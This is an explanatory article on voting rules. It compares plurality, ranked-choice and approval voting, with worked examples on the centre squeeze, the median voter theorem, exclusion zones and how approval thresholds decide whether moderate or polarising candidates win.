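# Do plurality, ranked-choice and approval voting favour moderates, and should they?

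## What do the three voting systems count, and what do "moderate" and "broadly liked" mean?

A voting system is a procedure for turning ballots into a result. When two candidates compete for one office, almost everyone agrees that the one more voters prefer should win. With three or more candidates, the same voters with the same opinions can elect different winners depending on what they may write on the ballot and how officials count the ballots. The French scholars Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over this problem in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes their dispute as still open.

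Much of the current debate about voting systems, especially in the United States, is over whether to replace plurality voting, the most common system, with ranked-choice or approval voting. Supporters of the replacements often promise winners who are more moderate or less divisive. It is an open question whether these systems deliver such winners, and also whether they should, since a candidate everyone can accept may be one few people want.

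### How each system finds a winner

Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Weber's *Approval Voting* describes the 1971 mayoral election in Ithaca, New York, which the Democratic nominee won with 29.1 per cent of the vote. The Republican nominee took 28.9 per cent, and two independent Republicans together took 31.8 per cent. That result and a similar one in a Senate race the year before led Weber to propose approval voting.

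Under ranked-choice voting, also called instant-runoff voting (IRV), voters rank the candidates. Officials count the first choices, and a candidate with more than half of them wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest first choices is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next name on it. Officials repeat this step until someone has a majority. San Francisco adopted the system in 2004, other American cities followed, and Alaska and Maine use it for statewide elections.

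American voters don't have to rank every candidate. A ballot that leaves some candidates unranked is called truncated, and it stops counting once every candidate it ranks has been eliminated. The winner therefore needs a majority only of the ballots that still count. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) give an example with 480 voters in which the winner beats the runner-up 240 to 230. Ten voters ranked only the eliminated candidate, so the winner has a majority of the remaining 470 ballots but exactly half of all those cast.

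Under approval voting, voters mark every candidate they approve of, and the candidate with the most marks wins. All marks count equally. A voter who loves one candidate and only tolerates another can mark both, which helps them equally, or mark only the favourite. The choice depends on the voter's approval threshold, the level of liking above which they mark a candidate.

### One electorate, three winners

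Suppose that 100 voters choose among three candidates, Left, Centre and Right, and that their preferences run as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 35 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 8 | Centre | Left | Right |
| 17 | Centre | Right | Left |

Left wins under plurality voting, with 40 votes to Right's 35 and Centre's 25. Under ranked-choice voting, no candidate has the 51 first choices needed to win outright, so Centre, who has the fewest, drops out. Eight of Centre's ballots go to Left and 17 to Right, and Right wins by 52 to 48.

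Yet Centre would beat either rival alone, by 60 to 40 against Left and by 65 to 35 against Right. A candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way vote is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method is any rule that elects this candidate whenever one exists. Sometimes none exists, because a majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. Left would lose to Centre and also to Right, by 48 to 52. So plurality voting has here elected the one candidate who would lose every two-way contest, a possibility Borda noticed in the eighteenth century.

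Ranked-choice voting avoids that outcome, but Centre still loses. All 75 supporters of Left and Right rank Centre second, but those second choices are never counted, because Centre is eliminated while Left and Right are both still in the race. This is a centre squeeze, the early elimination of a middle candidate who loses first choices to rivals on both sides.

The table does not show who would win under approval voting, because a ranking does not show how many candidates a voter would approve. If 20 of Left's supporters and 15 of Right's also approve of Centre, and everyone else marks only a favourite, Centre wins with 60 marks to Left's 40 and Right's 35. If all 100 voters mark only a favourite, the totals are the same as under plurality voting and Left wins. When Centre's supporters mark only Centre, it needs at least 16 marks from the other two camps to come first. If they all mark their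 second choices as well, Left rises to 48 and Right to 52, and Centre needs 28. Any claim about whom approval voting elects therefore depends partly on how many candidates voters are assumed to mark.

### Four rules for comparison

Researchers compare the three systems with several others, including Condorcet methods and the Borda count, both of which use rankings. In a Borda count with three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, and the candidate with the most points wins. In the example, Centre has 125 points, Left 88 and Right 87. Centre also wins under a Condorcet method, but the two methods can choose different winners. A candidate who narrowly wins every two-way contest can have fewer points than one who narrowly loses one contest and wins the rest by large margins.

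Two further rules use grades instead of rankings. In score voting, each voter gives each candidate a number, and the highest total wins. Approval voting is the simplest case, where the only scores are 0 and 1. In majority judgment, voters give verbal grades, such as "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. A candidate's median grade is the middle one when all their grades are put in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example, with numbers in place of verbal grades, in which these rules produce different winners.

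| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Voter 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Score voting elects A and majority judgment elects B. C is the Condorcet winner because voters 3, 4 and 5 all grade C above both of the others. All three results come from the same sincere grades, and each of the three can claim to be the group's choice.

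### Four people who might be "the moderate"

People arguing about voting reform easily confuse different descriptions of the winner. The think tank Sightline, in a survey of what people know about approval voting, lists "more moderate victors" among the benefits that proponents plausibly claim, and also expects winners who are "at least unobjectionable to most". Being moderate is different from being unobjectionable to most voters. People often also mix in two further ideas, that voters should agree about the winner and that the winner should please them most in total.

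An invented example shows how the four meanings differ. Five voters are ordered from left to right, so voter 3 is the median voter, with two voters on each side. Each voter rates four candidates from 0 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more means the voter finds the candidate acceptable.

| | Ines | Karl | Mona | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political position | centre | far left | centre-right | right |
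| Voter 1 (far left) | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Voter 2 (left) | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Voter 3 (median) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Voter 4 (right) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Voter 5 (far right) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Voters who find the candidate acceptable | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 27 | 20 | 29 |

Ines is the moderate candidate in the strict sense, because her position is closest to the median voter's. Karl is the most broadly acceptable. Mona is a low-variance candidate, whom voters rate similarly. Otto is the total-satisfaction winner, with the highest sum of ratings. He also wins under plurality and ranked-choice voting, and in every two-way vote, because three of the five voters like him best. In this electorate, approval voting elects Karl, who is the most radical candidate as well as the most broadly acceptable.

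The case is artificial, but each of the gaps in it has real counterparts. In *Stuck in the middle*, Zur (2019) studied centrist parties that many voters distrusted, such as Britain's Liberal Democrats and Germany's liberal Free Democrats, which lost badly despite standing close to a large share of voters on the left-right scale. Zur estimates that a British voter equally far from the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats was about one and a half times as likely to vote Conservative as Liberal Democrat in 2010, and ten times as likely in 2015. For a German voter equally far from the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, the odds in favour of the Christian Democrats rose from about 3 to 1 in 2009 to 16 to 1 in 2013. Neither the parties nor the voters had changed position enough to explain these shifts, which Zur attributes to the parties' image for competence, integrity and leadership.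 The estimates cover everything about a party apart from its left-right position, so the British figure may include some fear of wasting a vote on a small party.

A left-wing radical, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, had wide appeal in the 2012 French presidential election. During the first round, Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, asked people who had just voted at five polling stations to vote again under other rules, and weighted the answers to match the national result. Mélenchon had 11.1 per cent of the official vote and the centrist François Bayrou had 9.1 per cent. Under approval voting they were almost level, at 39.1 and 39.2 per cent. Baujard and colleagues call both "inclusive" candidates, whom many people like, though not necessarily strongly. An "exclusive" candidate, such as Marine Le Pen of the far right, stirs strong feelings for and against.

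No candidate in the French experiment, including Mélenchon, had the approval of half the voters. François Hollande, who went on to win the presidency, came nearest with 49.4 per cent. But when participants in one village could grade each candidate −1, 0 or +1, only about 30 per cent gave Mélenchon −1, and the figures for Bayrou and Hollande were similar. A good many people therefore neither approved of these candidates nor rejected them. Whether such a candidate is "acceptable to most" depends on whether indifferent voters count as finding him acceptable.

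Opinion polls have the same complication. Christian (2025) reports a Gallup poll of American adults in which 49 per cent viewed the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders favourably and 38 per cent unfavourably. For Pope Leo XIV the figures were 57 and 11 per cent. His unfavourable figure was low partly because he had been in office for only a couple of months and 31 per cent of respondents had no opinion of him.

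Agreement among voters has even less to do with merit. It depends on how close the ratings are, not how high, so a candidate whom everybody mildly dislikes equally scores perfectly on it. In the French experiment, voters largely agreed about Jacques Cheminade, a fringe candidate who averaged 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 20 and was approved by about 3 per cent of voters. Polarising candidates are the opposite, because some voters love them and others reject them. In the 100-voter example, Left is polarising, with the most first places (40) and the most last places (52).

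Total satisfaction is the hardest of the four to work out from a ballot, because it depends on how much voters like each candidate as well as the order in which they rank them. Brams, in *Comparison of Three Voting Systems*, describes five voters who give one candidate grades of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first has the higher total, 10 to 9, although four of the five voters prefer the second. In the 100-voter example, the result depends on how highly voters rate their second choices. If everyone rates their favourite at 10, their second choice at 2 and their last choice at 0, Left has the highest total, with 416 to Centre's 400 and Right's 384. If second choices rate a 3 instead, Centre has the highest, with 475 to Left's 424 and Right's 401. The rankings and all the two-way votes are the same in both cases.

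People treat the four ideas as one, perhaps partly because a popular kind of model makes them overlap. If voters care only about how close a candidate stands to them on a single line, the candidate nearest the median voter wins every two-way vote. If voters also cluster around the middle, that candidate will tend to be tolerable to many of them and to do well in total. Ines cannot come last in such a model, because nobody in it can distrust her. Studies that use these models measure moderation as distance from the median voter. That measure is clear and useful, but the results apply to "broadly liked" only to the extent that real voters judge candidates by position.

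### A claim of fact and a claim about aims

"Approval voting favours moderates" is a claim of fact. To test it, we need to specify the sort of moderate and the voting system used for comparison. In the 100-voter example, approval voting favours Centre compared with plurality voting, but not compared with a Condorcet method, under which Centre also wins. Once both are specified, evidence can come from the mathematics of the rules, simulations, experiments in which the same people vote in several ways, and the records of real elections.

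The claim that a voting system should elect the most broadly liked candidate is about aims, so election returns can't establish it. Weber notes in passing that before choosing among voting systems, one has to specify how to measure whether a winner represents the voters. In his example, just over half the voters slightly prefer one of two candidates, while the rest strongly prefer the other. People can agree on every fact about this electorate and still disagree about who should win. The relevant arguments are about what an election is for, whether strength of feeling should count, and what a majority may fairly impose on everyone else.

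Even careful writers move from predictions to value judgements with little notice. Brams and Fishburn (1988), in *Does Approval Voting Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, argue that approval voting tends to stop an extremist who is the favourite of a plurality but "anathema to the majority". Evidence could count against that prediction. They add that when a moderate wins instead, "the proverbial will of the majority will be expressed", which depends on what the majority's will is taken to be. In the 100-voter example, Centre beats each rival in a two-way vote with at least 60 votes but is the first choice of only 25 people. Someone who thinks two-way votes show the majority's will would be content with Centre's victory, but someone who thinks a winner should be many voters' first choice would not, and might take the French figures on Bayrou and Mélenchon as a reason not to adopt approval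 voting.

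## Does the way votes are counted help or hurt a candidate in the middle?

If candidates keep fixed positions and every voter ranks them honestly, mathematics can largely settle whether plurality voting, ranked-choice voting or a Condorcet method tends to elect someone near the middle. Real candidates move towards votes, and real voters sometimes vote tactically, but these assumptions isolate the effect of the counting method. They suit approval voting less well, because its result also depends on how far down their ranking each voter approves candidates.

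### Voters and candidates on a line

In the usual model, every voter and candidate has a position on a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). Voters rank the candidates by distance, nearest first, so a voter at 0.3 prefers a candidate at 0.45 to one at 0.1.

Some results need only a weaker assumption, known as single-peaked preferences. Under it, all voters agree on the order of the candidates from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. The assumption doesn't restrict how voters rank a candidate to the left of their favourite against one to the right. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, and the assumption excludes only the two that put the middle candidate last. The other four are the rankings in the 100-voter example with Left, Centre and Right.

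In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that single-peaked preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, and that this winner is the median voter's favourite candidate. This is the median voter theorem. Foley and Maskin (2025), in a primer that argues for Condorcet methods, give a short proof:

1. Call the median voter's favourite M, and compare M with any candidate R who stands further right.
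2. Every voter whose favourite is M, or someone to the left of M, prefers M to R, because R lies beyond M in the same direction.
3. These voters include the median voter and everyone to the median voter's left, which is more than half the electorate. So M beats R.
4. The mirror image of the argument shows that M also beats any candidate further left.

When preferences are single-peaked, a Condorcet method therefore elects the median voter's favourite, who is Centre in the 100-voter example. If voters also rank candidates by distance from their own position, and the two halves of the electorate mirror each other, the winner is the candidate nearest to 1/2. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to plurality or ranked-choice voting, because neither compares every pair of candidates.

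### How rivals take votes from the middle

Plurality voting allows vote splitting, in which two similar candidates divide the voters who would have elected either of them alone. A well-known case is the 1970 Senate race in New York, which helped prompt Weber to propose approval voting. Charles Goodell, a liberal Republican, and Richard Ottinger, a Democrat, received about 60 per cent of the vote between them, but James Buckley of the Conservative Party won. Grofman and Feld (2004) argue in *If you like the alternative vote…* that Buckley would probably have lost a two-way vote against either opponent.

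Ranked-choice voting can't elect a candidate who would lose to every other candidate one-on-one, because the winner must beat another candidate in the final round. It addresses vote splitting by eliminating one of the similar candidates and transferring those ballots to the other. But a candidate who would have gained from transfers can be eliminated before receiving them. This is called the centre squeeze, and it is easy to measure when voters and candidates are placed on a line from left to right.

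If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each votes for the nearest candidate, a candidate with a rival on each side gets the voters up to the halfway point to each rival. That share is half the distance between the two rivals, wherever the candidate stands between them. A candidate at the end of the row does better, because all the voters out to the edge have no closer candidate.

If voters are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 and three candidates stand at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the outer two get 35 per cent of first choices each and the centre candidate gets 30. Ranked-choice voting eliminates the centre candidate first, although that candidate would beat either rival by 65 to 35. The centre candidate also loses under plurality voting, because both rivals have more first choices. According to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025), the central candidate in three-candidate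 models of this sort often has the fewest first choices even when closest to the median voter.

With three candidates and single-peaked preferences, ranked-choice voting still elects the median voter's favourite in one case where plurality does not. If that candidate comes first in the count of first choices, both systems elect them. If they come second, they lose under plurality, but under ranked-choice voting they reach the final round and win it. If they come last, as Centre did with 25 votes, they lose under both.

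Grofman and Feld proved that with four candidates, too, ranked-choice voting elects the median voter's favourite whenever plurality voting does. A median favourite who comes second or third on first choices can also win under ranked-choice voting, but not under plurality. The result depends on which candidate is eliminated first and who receives that candidate's ballots. The proof assumes single-peaked preferences and honest voting, but nothing about how voters are spread along the line.

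### An interval that shuts out the extremes

*The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) proves that if voters are spread evenly over the line and at least one candidate is between 1/6 and 5/6, no one outside that interval can win under ranked-choice voting, however many candidates run. The paper calls such an interval an exclusion zone.

The proof follows the count round by round. Ranked-choice voting removes candidates one at a time, so unless all the candidates outside the interval are removed first, at some point only one candidate, x, is left inside it. There are then two possibilities.

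- **Rivals remain on both sides.** The nearest on the left is below 1/6 and the nearest on the right is above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart. Candidate x gets half that distance, which is more than a third of the vote. At least three candidates are still in the race and they can't all have more than a third, so somebody else is last and goes out.
- **Rivals remain on one side only.** Say they are all on the left, below 1/6. Since x is no further right than 5/6, the halfway point between x and the nearest rival is to the left of 1/2. Candidate x has more than half the vote and wins.

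The first case can repeat, but each repeat eliminates a candidate outside the interval, so x eventually wins. If no candidate starts inside the interval, the candidate nearest the centre wins.

The interval cannot be narrower than 1/6 to 5/6. If both rivals stand even slightly inside those points, a candidate at 1/2 gets less than a third of the vote and each rival gets more, as happens with candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

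The theorem's guarantee is loose because it covers the middle two-thirds of the electorate. A winner at 1/6 has only a sixth of the voters further out on that side. Someone who hears that ranked-choice voting "favours moderates" probably has a narrower group in mind. Within the middle two-thirds, the theorem does not guarantee that a more central candidate will beat a less central one.

### Plurality voting has no such interval

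Tomlinson and colleagues give an example with candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If voters are evenly spread, the candidates get 25, 10, 27.5 and 37.5 per cent of the vote. Plurality voting elects the candidate at 0.85, who is outside the central interval, because the three candidates inside it split the rest of the vote. Ranked-choice voting eliminates the candidate at 0.3 and then the one at 0.2, and the candidate at 0.4 wins by 62.5 per cent to 37.5.

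Under plurality voting, a candidate at any position except the two end points can win if enough others join the race outside the gap around that candidate. The newcomers split votes among themselves, while the candidate keeps the votes in the gap and eventually has the largest share. So no interval short of the whole line, end points aside, can prevent candidates outside it from winning. Tomlinson and colleagues show that this remains true when voters are spread unevenly, provided there are some voters on every stretch of the line.

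They also place the candidates at random. As the number of candidates grows, the position of the plurality winner approaches a uniform distribution, so the winner is as likely to come from one stretch of the line as from any other of the same length. The winner is whoever happens to have the widest gaps on either side, and wide gaps can occur anywhere. The winner's share of the vote also shrinks, to about 3 per cent with 100 candidates by their formula.

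Under ranked-choice voting, a candidate from outside the middle two-thirds of the political spectrum can win only if all the candidates are outside it. If candidates are placed at random, each has a one-in-three chance of being outside, so the chance that they all are is 1 in 27 with three candidates and 1 in 243 with five.

Few elections have 100 candidates, and parties don't choose candidates at random. A three-candidate election is more realistic, and the difference between the two systems is smaller there. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated the exact distribution of the winner's position under both systems with three candidates. The variance, which measures how widely winners scatter around the centre, is 23/540 for plurality voting and 25/864 for ranked-choice voting, so it is 1.472 times as large under plurality.

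| How the winner is chosen from three random candidates | Variance of the winner's position |
|---|---|
| By lot | 0.083 |
| Plurality voting | 0.043 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 0.029 |
| Condorcet method | 0.025 |

The first and last rows are benchmarks that follow from simple probability, since a lottery ignores position and a Condorcet method always elects the candidate nearest 1/2. Even plurality voting favours the middle compared with a lottery, and ranked-choice voting closes over three-quarters of the gap between plurality and a Condorcet method. On average, then, the centre squeeze does modest damage in this setting. That result depends heavily on the assumption that there are as many voters in the middle as anywhere else.

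### What polarisation does to the guarantee

The exclusion zone narrows as voters cluster towards the centre, so ranked-choice voting shuts out candidates across more of the line. As voters move towards the ends, the zone widens until it covers the whole line and no longer protects anyone. If voters are even more concentrated at the ends, ranked-choice voting can shut out candidates in the centre instead.

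Tomlinson and colleagues find that, when the two halves of the electorate mirror each other, the turning point comes when a third of all voters lie in the leftmost quarter of the line (0 to 0.25) and another third in the rightmost quarter (0.75 to 1). The table gives the results of their formulas for four such electorates, each with voters spread evenly within the outer quarters and within the middle half.

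| Voters in each outer quarter | Result under ranked-choice voting |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | A candidate between 0.21 and 0.79 shuts out everyone beyond that range |
| 25 per cent | A candidate between 0.17 and 0.83 shuts out everyone beyond that range |
| 30 per cent | A candidate between 0.08 and 0.92 shuts out everyone beyond that range |
| 40 per cent | Nobody between 0.42 and 0.58 can win if there is a candidate on each side of that range |

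The reversal has much the same cause as the original guarantee. In the last row, a third of the voters lie to the left of about 0.21. They are all closer to any candidate on the left, below 0.42, than to one in the middle, so the last candidate remaining on the left gets at least a third of the vote. The last candidate remaining on the right gets more than a third for the same reason. Any candidate in the middle therefore has less than a third and is eliminated before either of them.

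If candidates in the middle band lose, the winner is not necessarily a radical. In the last row, the winner could stand at 0.4. But the band widens as voters concentrate towards the ends of the line. If 40 per cent of them are in the outermost tenth of the line on each side, the band runs from 1/6 to 5/6, the same interval that is protected when voters are evenly spread.

Foley and Maskin think American politics has come close to this. They imagine that Rob Portman, the retiring Republican senator, had run as an independent in Ohio's 2022 Senate race against the Republican JD Vance and the Democrat Tim Ryan. Their "educated guess" is that Vance would have had 46 per cent of first choices, Ryan 38 and Portman 16. Portman would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40 head to head, but ranked-choice voting would have eliminated him first. Because these numbers are guesses, they illustrate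 the squeeze but aren't evidence of it. Alaska's 2022 special House election is a recorded case, with full ballots.

### With five candidates, plurality can do better

Tomlinson and colleagues proved that with up to four candidates, and an electorate whose halves mirror each other, ranked-choice voting never elects a more extreme candidate than plurality voting does. With three candidates, the plurality winner has the most first choices, so can't be eliminated first. If the ranked-choice winner is someone else, the third candidate must be eliminated first, which leaves these two in the final round. The more moderate of them wins that round, so the ranked-choice winner can't be the more extreme one.

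The rule can fail with five candidates, as it does when they stand at 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and voters are again evenly spread. Results are given as percentages of the vote.

| Position | First count | After 1 goes out | After 0.01 goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.5 | 10.5 | out |
| 0.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 10 | out | out |

Under plurality voting, the candidate at 0.5 wins because the extremists take votes from the candidates at 0.2 and 0.8. Under ranked-choice voting, the extremists are eliminated first and their ballots transfer to those two candidates. The candidate at 0.5 gains no votes, falls from first place to last, and is eliminated next. The candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 then tie, and one of them wins.

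Grofman and Feld had found the same thing two decades earlier with candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91 on a scale of 100. The candidate at 50 leads the first count with 21 per cent, but is eliminated after the two outermost candidates drop out and the rivals at 29 and 71 rise to 39.5 per cent each. They also cite simulations by Anthony McGann in which ranked-choice voting elects the Condorcet winner more often than plurality voting does under almost any spread of voters on a line. The five-candidate cases are exceptions to this general tendency and depend on extremists on both flanks drawing first choices away from the centre's nearest rivals.

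A Condorcet method avoids both problems. It elects the candidate nearest the centre, so every interval centred on 1/2 is an exclusion zone, even the single point 1/2. This holds however polarised the voters are, as long as they are distributed symmetrically around 1/2.

The centre squeeze comes from judging who is weakest by first choices alone, not from eliminating candidates in rounds. Grofman and Feld mainly study the Coombs rule, which also eliminates candidates one at a time but removes the one with the most last places. When preferences are single-peaked, only the two candidates at the ends of the row can be anybody's last choice, so a median favourite with rivals on both sides can't be eliminated. A median favourite at the end of the row is also safe, because a majority puts the opposite end last. Under these preferences, the Coombs rule therefore always elects the median voter's favourite.

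All these comparisons assume complete ballots. In simulations based on survey data, McCune and colleagues find that realistic ballots considerably reduce the advantage of Condorcet methods over ranked-choice voting.

### More than one dimension

Voters may care about two issues, such as taxes and immigration, where a view on one doesn't predict a view on the other. Candidates then have positions on a plane, and the median voter theorem no longer applies. For example, three voters might sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with one candidate a short step clockwise from each voter on the circle through the corners. If the candidates are A, B and C in clockwise order, the voters rank them A-C-B, B-A-C and C-B-A. Each candidate beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so there is no Condorcet winner. The meaning of "moderate" also becomes less clear,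 since no voter is the median on both issues.

Caplin and Nalebuff show in *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) that, under certain conditions on how voters' preferences are distributed, no alternative can win 64 per cent of the vote against the average voter's favourite position. A bare majority might still prefer something else to that position.

Elections without a Condorcet winner seem to be rare. Foley and Maskin cite a study of 185 American ranked-choice elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. All but two had a Condorcet winner, and so did all but one of 155 such elections in New South Wales. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) describes one of the American exceptions, a 2021 race for a Minneapolis city council seat. Yusra Arab would have beaten Cam Gordon, Gordon would have beaten Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah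 beat Arab in the final round by 4,056 votes to 4,037.

A second dimension matters more for the centre squeeze, because a candidate has at most two neighbours on a line but can have more on a plane. Suppose voters are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and one candidate is in the exact centre. Four others are on the lines from the centre to the midpoints of the sides, each 0.44 from the centre and close to the edges, which are 0.5 away. The centre candidate gets 19.4 per cent of first choices and each of the others gets 20.2 per cent. Ranked-choice voting eliminates the centre candidate first, even though that candidate would beat any of the others head to head by 72 to 28. If voters were spread evenly along a line instead, rivals this far from the centre could not squeeze out the candidate there.

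Their earlier paper had left open whether ranked-choice voting has an exclusion zone in two or more dimensions. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025), in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, proved that with voters spread evenly over a rectangle, or a box of any higher dimension, it has none apart from the whole space. The argument runs as follows:

1. An exclusion zone must contain the centre, because the centre beats any other position in a two-way vote. If it were outside, it could beat somebody inside.
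2. If a candidate inside the zone can lose some election to a candidate at another position, that position must be in the zone as well.
3. The authors build a chain of ranked-choice elections. The centre loses the first, the winner of each election loses the next, and a candidate in a corner of the box wins the last. Every winner in the chain, including the corner, must therefore be in the zone.
4. A corner loses to every other position in a two-way vote, so by the second step every position is in the zone.

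This removes the guarantee but doesn't show how often extremists win. The elections in the chain were constructed by hand, and centrists may do much better in typical ones. Some two-dimensional electorates also differ from boxes in having an exclusion zone. Tomlinson and colleagues construct an irregular one in which voters divide sharply on one issue and only mildly on another. The larger camp has about 60 per cent of the voters. The last candidate left in the zone receives all of that camp's votes and wins, so candidates at the far end of the smaller camp cannot win. The zone depends on the size of the larger camp, and the winner may well be one of that camp's own extremists.

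The same paper replaces the line with friendship networks in 56 New Jersey middle schools and assumes that pupils vote for the candidate the fewest friendships away. Thirty-three of the networks probably had an approximate exclusion zone, but on average it contained 95 per cent of the pupils, and those outside it were mostly on the fringes. Checking for an exact zone in a large network is computationally very hard, and *A Tractability Boundary for Exclusion Zones in Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) examines this difficulty for particular types of network.

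Simulations are more informative than guarantees about typical outcomes. McCune and Wilson simulated 100,000 three-candidate elections for each of several electorates and counted how often ranked-choice voting chose the weakest candidate by various measures, such as having the most last places. With complete ballots and single-peaked preferences, the candidate with the most last places can't win. The middle candidate has no last places, so a majority must rank that candidate last, and he or she would lose any two-way final round. When the simulations covered two issues, the candidate with the most last places won 1.3 per cent of elections if voters clustered around one central point, and 8.5 per cent if they divided into opposing camps on both issues.

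By another measure, the worst candidate is the one with the greatest total distance from the voters. In the doubly divided electorate, ranked-choice voting elected that candidate in 2.7 per cent of elections with complete ballots. When each voter had a 35 per cent chance of ranking only one candidate, roughly the typical rate in American three-candidate elections, the figure rose to 21.2 per cent. McCune and Wilson trace most of the bad results in their models to a centre squeeze. In most of the other electorates they tried, the figures were below 5 per cent, so severe failures seem to need deep polarisation.

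## Does approval voting favour candidates whom few people dislike?

Supporters of approval voting often expect it to help candidates whom most people find acceptable, because an approval counts the same whether the voter's support is weak or strong. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) reports a common criticism that voters have no obvious principle for deciding how good a candidate must be to earn their approval.

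Whether approval voting favours candidates whom few people dislike depends on how voters decide whom to approve. If they approve everyone they find tolerable, the candidate acceptable to the most voters wins. If they approve only candidates they are enthusiastic about, the winner is the one with the most enthusiasts, who may also be the one the most voters dislike.

### Average rating and spread

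A simple model shows how much depends on the approval threshold. Suppose every voter privately rates each candidate, and the ratings of a candidate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean, m, is the candidate's average rating. Its standard deviation, s, measures how much voters disagree, with about two-thirds of them within one standard deviation of the mean. If every voter marks the candidates they rate above the same threshold, t, the share of voters approving a candidate is

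Φ((m − t)/s)

The fraction in brackets is the number of standard deviations by which the average rating exceeds the threshold. The function Φ turns that number into the share of voters whose ratings are above the threshold. It gives 50 per cent when the average is exactly at the threshold, 84 per cent when it is one standard deviation above, and 16 per cent when it is one below.

Suppose voters' ratings of candidate A average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and their ratings of B average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 3. B is better liked on average but much more polarising.

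| Approval threshold | Voters approving A (per cent) | Voters approving B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98 | 80 |
| 5 | 84 | 69 |
| 5.75 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 16 | 43 |
| 8 | 2 | 31 |

At a threshold of 5, A wins despite the lower average, because hardly anyone rates A below 5, while many voters strongly dislike B. Critics have this kind of result in mind when they warn of mediocre winners. At a threshold of 7, the same agreement among voters about A makes A lose, because hardly anyone rates A above 7 either.

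More disagreement about a candidate pulls their approval towards 50 per cent, which hurts a candidate whose average rating is above the approval threshold and helps one whose average is below it. Low variance is therefore an advantage only for candidates whom the average voter likes enough to approve. If two candidates have the same average, the polarising one gets more approvals than the steady one once the threshold rises above that average. Here the switch happens at a slightly lower threshold, 5.75, because B has the higher average.

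Ratings of a real polarising candidate may form two clusters instead of a single bell curve. If 60 per cent of voters rate a candidate at 9 and the rest at 1, the candidate gets 60 per cent approval at any threshold between those ratings. Against A, this candidate loses by 84 to 60 at a threshold of 5 and wins by 60 to 16 at a threshold of 7, so the winner still depends on the threshold.

Thresholds also differ from voter to voter, which weakens the effect. If they vary around an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, independently of how voters rate A or B, A's lead over B shrinks from 84–69 to 67–66. Some voters' thresholds are now above their ratings of A, and few voters rate A highly enough to make up for them.

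### Why plurality voting rewards strong feelings

Under plurality voting, only first choices count, so a candidate gains nothing from being a voter's close second. This favours polarising candidates, who are the first choice of more voters.

Suppose three candidates each have an average rating of 6, and each voter's ratings of the three are independent. One candidate is polarising, with ratings that have a standard deviation of 3, while the other two candidates' ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The polarising candidate gets about 43 per cent of first choices and the other two get about 29 per cent each. The polarising candidate also gets the same share of last places, but plurality voting counts only first choices. Any two of the three would tie in a two-way vote.

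The polarising candidate could average 5.25 and still narrowly lead the first count, even though they would lose a two-way vote against either rival by 59 to 41. Under ranked-choice voting, they would lose in the final round.

A larger field increases the distortion. With nine steady rivals instead of two, and all averages back at 6, the polarising candidate gets about 31 per cent of first choices and each rival about 8 per cent, because the rivals split the voters who like several of them. The number of candidates does not change approval totals as long as the threshold stays the same.

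| Rule | Polarising candidate (per cent) | Each steady rival (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, three candidates | 43 | 29 |
| Plurality, ten candidates | 31 | 8 |
| Approval, threshold 5 | 63 | 84 |
| Approval, threshold 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Approval, threshold 7 | 37 | 16 |

At a threshold of 7, the polarising candidate gets over twice as many votes as each rival. This advantage is bigger than under plurality voting with three candidates, but smaller than with ten. So when voters approve only candidates they rate highly, approval voting can favour polarising candidates more than plurality voting does in a small field, and less in a large one.

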